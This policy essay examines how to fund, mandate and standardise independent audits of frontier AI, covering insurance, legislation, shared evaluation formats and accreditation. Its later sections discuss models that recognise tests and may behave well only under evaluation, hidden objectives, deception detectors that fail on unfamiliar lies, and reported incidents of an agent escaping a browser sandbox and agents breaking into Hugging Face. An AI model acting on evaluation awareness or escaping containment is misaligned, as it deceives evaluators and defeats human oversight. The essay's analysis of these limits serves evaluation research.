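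In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that it matters little whether the law puts existing liability on the provider or on the firms that use its model. If part of it moves to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and everyone invests as before. New liability, by contrast, leads to more safety training when training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it mainly lowers profits, and investment in safety may fall with them. Fees can adjust this way only between companies that have a contract, so who is liable matters much more when the victim is an outsider.

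The most serious objection to relying on liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $20 million, because it would go bankrupt first. A testing programme that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $100 million a year and the developer's expected payout by $10 million. If the programme costs $40 million a year, the developer will skip it, even under a law that holds it fully liable.

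Compulsory insurance can fix part of this. Suppose the law requires the developer to carry $100 billion of cover. The developer and its insurer would then together expect to pay $120 million a year, and halving the risk would save them $60 million. That is more than the programme costs, and the insurer has good reason to reduce the premium of a developer that runs it.

Insurance encourages safety testing only if the insurer can tell a developer that tests well from one that doesn't. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, because a careful developer saves almost nothing. Insurers would therefore want evaluations and audits, and might pay for some of them. But nobody has a long record of catastrophic AI accidents to set premiums from, so an insurer would have to rely on evaluations far more than a car insurer relies on a vehicle inspection.

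Insurance also pays only up to a limit, which leaves $80 billion of the damage in the example uncovered. Insurers can go bankrupt too, particularly if one flaw in a widely used model leads to claims from many policyholders at once. No court or insurer can compensate anyone for extinction, the loss that dominates Jones's calculation of how much society should spend.

Insurers have asked whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to answer quickly, whichever way they decide. They also want public contracts to require frontier developers to carry explicit cover for AI risks and to undergo audits, with particularly strict audit requirements in fields such as health and defence. Two contributors to their paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the insurance rule. Governments would probably pay part of the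 cost of the audits themselves, through higher contract prices.

### Licensed private regulators

A government can require developers to pay for checks beforehand, because payment after a catastrophe may be impossible. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a way to do this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for its business. The government would supervise the regulators and could take away their licences.

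Private regulators are attractive mainly because they have a reason to invent better and cheaper methods. A regulator that finds a way to test for deception at half the cost can keep part of the saving or win customers from its rivals. It can also pay specialists more than a government agency usually can. Developers pay for all of this, so the budget for oversight can grow with the industry.

Developers may choose the regulator that asks the least of them. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by checking regulators' results. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for a lenient regulator to show up in the figures. But catastrophes are rare, so a regulator that misses a serious danger and one that controls it well may both report none for years. The government would have to judge the quality of the regulators' testing directly, which requires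 much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar but voluntary scheme. Private bodies chosen by the state would certify developers, and certification would give a developer some protection in court if its model injured someone. Developers would pay for certification because it lowered their expected legal costs. But the protection would weaken victims' claims, so a certificate that was too easy to get would reduce the incentive from liability without replacing it with much.

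AB 1405, another California bill, would require AI auditors to register with the state. Registration might make customers more willing to trust an auditor, but it would not oblige any developer to hire one.

### Requirements to buy audits

The FRONTIER Act, the main federal proposal in the United States, would create that obligation. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. They turned part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into this separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

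A bill summarized by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Further duties depend on how much a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary, large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model could cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Tsoy's travel agencies have little reason to pay to prevent such harms.

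Such a law would create steady but small demand for audits. Suppose five developers qualified and each bought one audit a year. Auditors would have completed five audits after one year, ten after two, 20 after four and 40 after eight. Any saving from each doubling of experience would therefore take twice as long to arrive as the one before. The law would reduce audit costs more if it also led customers and insurers to ask smaller developers for audits.

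The bill had not become law by December 1, 2026. It went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Congress was moving slowly on AI in general. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. By November 18, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

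*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would also override only state laws less strict than the bill itself. State measures that make developers pay for outside checks, such as Illinois's SB 315, would therefore survive wherever they were stricter than the federal rules.

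Any bill that has not passed by the end of the current Congress in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would go further. Her framework, published in October 2026 and so far only an outline, calls for independent audits before developers release the models it covers, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a developer released several models in a year, this would create more work for auditors than an annual cycle would. The delay would also cost developers money, because a finished model earns nothing from customers while it waits for its audit.

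The European Union already has a version of this requirement. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the chapter on safety and security commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to their own testing. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while there is a shortage, but it means the Code creates the least demand for paid evaluations where evaluators are scarcest.

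In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Independent auditors are to assess the companies' internal controls, and a board committee is to oversee the results. The accord could bring auditors six large customers. But it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so this demand will last only as long as the companies choose to honour the accord. Gan points out that the accord also does not specify an amount of computing power for safety research.

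### Compliance costs and smaller developers

An audit costs about the same for large and small developers, so requiring every developer to have one favours large companies. A $5 million audit would add 0.05 percent to the expenses of a developer that spends $10 billion a year and 5 percent to those of one that spends $100 million. Staff time, secure access for the auditors and delayed releases add to the cost.

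OpenAI supports requiring independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It may believe that audits make AI safer, but it could also pay for them more easily than most of its competitors, so its support is weak evidence that the rules would be cheap for anyone else.

The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers are meant to protect smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spares smaller ones unnecessary red tape. This describes who would have to comply but doesn't estimate the cost. Few published estimates exist of what a frontier audit costs, so it is hard to say where the spending threshold should be.

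The tiers address much of the objection about entry, because a new company would not pay for annual audits until it had grown. Counting affiliates' spending also makes it harder for a large company to avoid the requirements by splitting itself up. Companies just below the threshold would still have an incentive to stay there, but increasing the duties gradually would weaken it.

Exempting small spenders could leave dangerous models unaudited, because a company's budget is only a rough guide to how dangerous its model is. If training becomes cheaper, a developer below the spending threshold could build a model as capable as those that needed an audit a few years earlier. It would probably also have fewer assets to lose in a lawsuit, and so less reason to test. A government could lower the threshold and make such a developer buy an audit it can barely afford, or it could pay for the audit itself.

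## The case for common standards

Cheaper audits would make that choice easier, whoever pays. Supporters of common standards think evaluators and developers waste money by repeating one another's tests, rewriting the same software and negotiating every contract from scratch. Agreeing on standards could remove some of this waste without a subsidy. But "standardisation" can mean four kinds of agreement, which reduce different costs.

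| What organisations agree on | Example | Cost it could cut |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats and software | One file layout for all test results | Duplicated runs and repeated integration work |
| Test protocols | The same tasks and scoring rules | Duplicated runs, because one result can serve several parties |
| Levels of assurance | A grade for how deeply an auditor looked | Buyers' difficulty in comparing audits |
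| Accreditation | A list of approved evaluators | Checking evaluators' quality and negotiating their access |

Mistakes do more damage in some standards than in others. A clumsy file format is a nuisance, but a weak test that every developer has to pass could give false reassurance for years.

### Paying four times for the same run

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, describes in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) how organisations pay to repeat one another's tests. A developer runs a set of benchmarks, an academic group repeats part of it, an audit organisation tests the model versions it cares about, and a journalist runs tests again to check the leaderboard. Most of them publish only a single accuracy figure, without the prompts, the model's individual answers or the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools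 and work through many steps. The next team can't build on that figure alone, so it runs the test again.

Suppose four organisations each pay $10,000 for the same run, or $40,000 in total. If they share, one does the run and spends another $3,000 documenting it, and the other three spend $1,500 each checking the files. The total falls to $17,500. Sharing saves money as long as documentation and checking together cost less than $30,000.

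The organisation that does the run pays $13,000, $3,000 more than if it kept the results to itself, so each of the four has a reason to wait for another to go first. They could split the total cost equally, at $4,375 each, but someone would have to organise that.

The coalition's answer is Every Eval Ever, a common file format with a public database of results. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores and how to interpret them, and optionally every question and answer (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, *Every Eval Ever*, 2026). The settings can change scores a great deal. Evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the exam-style benchmark MMLU because they used different software to run it. The database can hold both scores, with records that show why they differ.

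By May 2026, contributors had added more than 200,000 results, and the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the extra cost of agent evaluations and repeated trials. This is the cost of rebuilding the collection rather than money saved, since nobody was going to repeat every run.

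The coalition's post also claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all techniques for shortening benchmarks combined. It gives no calculation, and the claim looks too strong for agent evaluations. Using a result twice halves its cost per use, while the same post reports that running only tasks of medium difficulty cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

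Sharing probably saves the least on dangerous-capability tests of a new frontier model. Few organisations get to test such a model before release, they often look for different dangers, and they can't publish a transcript that contains a working attack.

### Common software

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free evaluation software, reduces the work of setting up a test. Each task consists of a set of questions or problems, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the attempts. An evaluator can run the same task on another company's model by changing a setting, and can share it with another organisation that uses Inspect. Without common software, the second organisation would have to rebuild the task to fit its own system.

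Inspect seems well established, but the evidence is indirect and doesn't show how many evaluators use it or how much time it saves them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governmental members including the UK, the US and the EU, recommends that evaluators start by surveying public benchmarks and names Inspect as software with many of them already installed. Batzner and colleagues list Inspect as one of three widely used evaluation frameworks and built a converter for each.

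Inspect also has competitors, and the main frameworks save results in incompatible formats. Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats in their database. A common results format such as theirs is easier to adopt than a single program for everyone because evaluators can keep the software they already know.

### Test once, share the result

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would develop the tests together. A developer of any size could have Scale AI test its model once and, if it wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world. Scale AI argued that this would spare governments from building costly testing facilities of their own.

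The plan would have spared small developers from dealing with each institute separately. But sharing was optional, so a developer could keep a poor result to itself. Scale named mathematics, reasoning and coding as subjects, which do not directly test whether a model can help build a weapon. Because of its main business, Scale might also have tested its own customers' models. The announcement reported no results, so it is evidence that both parties thought sharing worthwhile, but not that it saved money.

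Ten institutes can accept the same result only if they agree on what makes a test sound. The NAAIMES guidance, published in July 2026, is a first attempt at such agreement. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and graders, but how they obtain the answers can vary with the purpose. They should hold the prompt and settings constant to find out whether a particular prompt works better on one model than another. If they want to find out the most a model can do, they may need to adapt the prompt to it, and should record each change and its effect.

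Adapting prompts to each model is sensible, because a prompt that suits one company's model may make another's look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. But two evaluators can then follow the same guidance and get different scores, so an institute that receives another evaluator's result would still have to read how it was obtained.

The guidance covers automated tests that use existing tasks. It leaves out agent evaluations, attacks on a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Those are central to frontier safety and among the hardest to run, so the agreement reached so far covers the tests where common standards save the least. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will pay particular attention to agents next. NIST is preparing a broader standard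 for testing all kinds of AI. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models, because some of the practices they need matter less for narrower systems.

### Grading the audit

A bank that wants an audited AI model may find one company offering a $1 million audit and another offering a $3 million audit. If the bank can't tell what the extra $2 million buys, it has little reason to prefer the more expensive audit, and auditors have little reason to offer it. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would give banks and auditors a common label for the difference.

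At AAL-1, today's best practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the whole organisation. Auditors would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund the research needed to make the top two levels possible.

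The levels describe how much confidence to place in an audit's findings, so a high level doesn't mean a model is safe. An AAL-2 audit could find poor safeguards at one company, while an AAL-1 audit finds nothing wrong at a company with worse safeguards. Buyers need the findings as well as the level, so Brundage and colleagues also propose a standard structure for audit reports.

Auditors could also disagree about how much access is enough for AAL-2, and an auditor that wants business has a reason to accept less. The levels are therefore of little use unless somebody checks the auditors.

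### Approving evaluators and settling access

Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said at a 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for knowing which outside evaluators to trust, and in which fields, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements, so that a firm could qualify to test for cyber risk but not for biological risk. The programme would be overseen by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the US. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

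California has started to develop common standards for AI evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate audit. Europe's Code of Practice calls for qualified outside evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on a workshop about the qualifications and independence they should have.

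Accreditation could also make access cheaper to arrange. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually share non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. With six evaluators and five developers, that could mean 30 separate negotiations. If each evaluator proved once that it could keep information confidential, and each developer adopted one set of terms, that would take 11 decisions, plus any exceptions for particular tests.

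Several groups have begun to draft such terms. A paper by the think tank RUSI (2026), written with Google's support, proposes a common vocabulary and common tiers of access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to give evaluators who work inside the company the same access as highly privileged staff. Developers could redact sensitive material before publication, but only for a limited time. The forum has also written a fuller standard, AEF-1, whose early users include METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

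Written terms might help evaluators in what NPR calls a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess, but a developer can ignore terms that no customer or law obliges it to accept. SecureBio's four days with Astra fell well short of what evaluators' own voluntary standard recommends.

### When a standard makes testing worse

Early standards can lock in weak methods, which are common in AI evaluation. The coalition's post describes a review of 17 agent benchmarks, 12 of which lacked suitable held-out tasks to check whether an agent had overfitted to the published ones. In the original version of another benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline customer-service tasks. Researchers can fix or abandon a benchmark like that as soon as they find the fault, but if a regulator required it, developers would have to keep paying for it until the rules changed.

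Expiry dates would limit the damage. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true, since a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input, so one test doesn't settle how it behaves. A standard could also lapse automatically unless its authors renewed it. Repeating tests costs money, but sharing them would still save some. If the result in the $10,000 example lapsed every three months, the four organisations would spend $70,000 a year on shared runs, compared with $160,000 on separate ones.

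When certification depends on a known set of tasks, developers also have more reason to train on those tasks or close copies. The NAAIMES guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private, which conflicts with the coalition's wish to share complete records. UK AISI describes a compromise from Canada's safety institute, in which evaluators publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as cyber datasets. Accredited evaluators could check the withheld tasks. Everyone else would have to trust those evaluators, so a poor accreditation scheme would also make secret tests less credible.

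Evaluators can also meet a standard's formal requirements and still have a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has loopholes that ordinary conflict-of-interest policies close. On the AEF-1 checklist, evaluators state whether their staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR answered no in its assessment of Anthropic, although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman found the example in METR's own disclosures, but anyone who read only that answer would have missed the conflict. Some of the gaps are easy to close; the journal *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

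Longer checklists won't catch everything, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into box-ticking. They would standardise the steps of an audit but let auditors choose their own methods and measures. This makes audits harder to compare and more dependent on the auditor's competence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company could use a certificate from a narrow audit to answer complaints about harms the auditor never examined.

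Finally, sharing results can remove useful replication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists independent methods as one thing an outside assessment can add. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford test suite, and compared the results with the official records. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, which had scored zero. The new run produced real answers, some of which earned points. On another benchmark, the same instructions had selected different test questions. These problems might have stayed hidden if everyone had reused the official results. But the common format made them easier to find, because it let the researchers compare the two runs answer by answer.

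Four organisations rarely need four runs to get this benefit. If each run has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, organisations that share one run have a 10 percent chance of all relying on a bad result. With a second, independent run, the chance that both are faulty is 1 percent. The second run raises the total cost in the example from $17,500 to $27,500, which is still $12,500 less than four separate runs. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum makes a similar request for whole assessments, asking developers to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

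The arithmetic assumes that faults in the two runs are unrelated. If two evaluators download the same task and run it in Inspect, any error in the task will affect both runs, and their matching scores will look like confirmation. For the results that matter most, at least one of them should build its own version of the task, even though that gives up some of the saving from common software.

### Fixing the report and leaving the test open

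A reporting standard carries less risk than a standard test. It might require evaluators to publish their settings, scaffold, computing budget and number of attempts, while leaving them free to choose the tasks. An evaluator with a better method could use it immediately, without seeking approval. The saving is smaller and less certain because four organisations could still run four different tests, but each could judge whether another's result was an adequate substitute for running its own.

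Even the report is hard to standardise completely. UK AISI lists how flexible report templates should be among the international network's open questions, because evaluations vary so much. For example, a template for a multiple-choice test has no field for recording what the human defenders did in a cyber exercise.

Evaluators also leave voluntary forms incomplete. In the Every Eval Ever database, 98 percent of results don't identify the service that ran the model, although the same model can give different results on different services. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a stricter format would exclude many existing results. That is reasonable for an archive of past tests, but whoever pays for a new evaluation could make a complete record a condition of payment.

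## The case that more money would buy little assurance

Subsidies, compulsory audits and common standards would all lead to more testing, but sceptics doubt that people would learn much from it. They argue that a model may behave differently once the test is over, that evaluators lack time and access more than money, and that much of the work presented as safety mainly makes models more capable or improves companies' reputations.

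Some evaluators share the first of these doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in September 2026 that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

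Many existing tests are also poorly made. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 recent benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few measured capabilities rigorously. More money could fix some of that by funding better test design. It is less clear that money can fix a test that the model can distinguish from ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

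A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave well only in tests. It may also behave worse in tests if it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation probably came from a benchmark or a live product. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, from 0 to 1. From these scores they calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

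The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. Some of the signal was unrelated to testing. Every model judged Claude's conversations more likely to be real than those of other models, and in a separate experiment, which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues also asked the models outright, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and may not act on what it notices.

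Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about tests in models' chains of thought, and this changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Recognising a test probably distorts some results, but nobody yet knows by how much.

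A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its transcripts doesn't reliably show whether it has. In one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, about 9 percent of the transcripts contained a remark about being in a test, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). The same paper discusses an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, trained models not to scheme. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so part of the drop may have come from recognising the test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

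An invented example shows why more testing may not help. Suppose one model in ten would behave dangerously in use. A safe model always passes the test. A dangerous one fails 80 percent of the time, unless it recognises the test, in which case it always passes. If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 2 percent, and enough repeated passes can bring it close to zero. If half of the dangerous models always recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6 percent, and even endless repeats would leave it at about 5 percent, because those models would pass every time.

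Because of this problem, evaluations are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, which is what assurance requires. When Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, it showed that it had the ability, whether or not it knew about the test. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill or may have held back.

Interpretability might offer a way round this. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals to try this, and developers rarely give it.

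### What a larger budget cannot buy

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting only days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. Several testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation. An evaluator with more money could hire more staff, but they would all have to use the same capped connection.

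Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these limits exist because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. More money for evaluators would not give a developer a reason to wait longer.

Access was also limited after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026). They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

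Goyal and colleagues then tried to measure how far an auditor can make up for poor access with other resources. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many of its responses the auditor had, and how large the auditor's network was. The lowest level of access included only the model's final answer, the next added the numerical scores behind that answer, and further levels added the model's internal layers one at a time. The researchers ran each combination 64 times and looked for combinations that gave equally good audits. If an auditor with little access and many responses does as well as one with more access and few responses, the two resources can replace each other.

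| Audit task | Models audited | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More responses cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. More access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. |
| Detect when a developer has swapped in the answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Auditors that saw only final answers did no better than chance, however many they had. Access to scores and internal layers helped most. |
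| Detect lies | Four language models | With 3,000 replies and no internal layers, AUROC averaged 0.90. With 100 replies and one layer, it averaged 0.92. With 3,000 replies and one layer, it reached 0.98. |

The second task is the sceptics' best evidence, because no amount of data in it made up for missing access. The first task is evidence against them, since an auditor with money for more queries would do a better job from outside. The models in both tasks were tiny and artificial. "Computing power" also meant the size of the auditor's network, so the results don't show whether a larger token budget would improve a test of an AI agent.

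*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. In these cases, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access needed to run it were at most partly independent. For one exercise, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran any of the models.

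Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls and a developer's free credits as one it controls only partly. On that view, grant money buys some independence. Money also buys test materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one unpublished software flaw for a hard cyber test can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

So the shortage of access is a stronger objection to subsidy alone than to evaluation in general. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in the NPR report that the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. Evaluations required only before release could still come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing.

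### Doubts about looking inside

Better access would help less if evaluators could not interpret what they saw. The difficulty shows in the lie detectors built by Goyal and colleagues, who trained them on replies from models prompted to lie about simple facts. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind.

The researchers then tried the detectors on other kinds of lie, including a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and a model deliberately choosing a wrong answer for such a user. The average fell to 0.67, and the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing on deliberately wrong answers. More training data often made the detectors slightly worse at catching unfamiliar lies, and access to more layers did the same for some kinds of lie. The likely reason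 is that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

Nobody can collect labelled examples of a kind of deception that no one has yet seen. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its detector is 99 percent accurate on its own test, even if the detector misses the lies that matter. Spending more on the same kind of training data would raise the reported score but would not help the detector catch those lies.

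Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model questions failed. This is good evidence that deep access helps investigators, but weaker evidence for interpretability tools, because the successful team also had the training data and the organisers had made sure there was something to find. A team that finds nothing in a commercial model can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the tools failed to detect one.

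### Paying for capability under another name

Even an interpretability tool that works may mainly improve the product. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3, a model design from December 2022 that could handle longer texts than the transformer, the standard design for language models. Its inventors borrowed an idea from interpretability research. This is a small spillover, though, and few such ideas have lasted as models grew larger.

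A more recent case has more direct commercial value. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used signals from inside a model to estimate its confidence in its own statements, then rewarded it in training for those it was confident in. This cut made-up facts by 58 percent and cost about a hundredth as much as having another capable AI model judge the answers. Fewer made-up facts make a model both safer and easier to sell, so developers have good reason to pay for this work themselves.

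The same confusion affects benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and combined them into one capability score for each model:

capability of model i = (B × PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of scaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. PC₁, the first principal component, is a list of weights, one per test, chosen to make the combined score vary as much as possible across models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. The researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They called a correlation below 40 percent low. For comparison,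 the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

Several well-known safety benchmarks were no better at measuring something separate from capability. The correlation with capability was 82 percent for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81 percent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Most bias tests had low correlations. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the correlation was minus 67 percent, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

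The choice of measure can determine whether a model appears safer. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 96 percent correlation with plain accuracy, while a purer measure had a 20 percent correlation. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better Brier score and call it progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone intends it. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting its score on part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, when scores on that part have a 77 percent correlation with capability.

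A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the paper's authors, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, which alone could produce the correlation. One author agreed that the figures don't establish a cause and might not hold for later models, but still thought them a useful guide to which problems will shrink as models improve. That is the right way to use them when deciding what to fund, because developers will improve anyway on a benchmark that rises with capability, even if it measures something valuable.

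According to the summary, the analysis left out tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Astra's cyber tests are of this kind, and they are supposed to track capability. The charge of safetywashing therefore applies to claims that a model has become safer, and much less to tests for dangerous capabilities.

Later work supports only part of the charge. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that more capable models were not consistently safer or less safe. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was minus 0.44, but this shrank to minus 0.16 when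 19 more models were added.

Wang and colleagues found that safety benchmarks rank the same models in different orders. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can look cautious.

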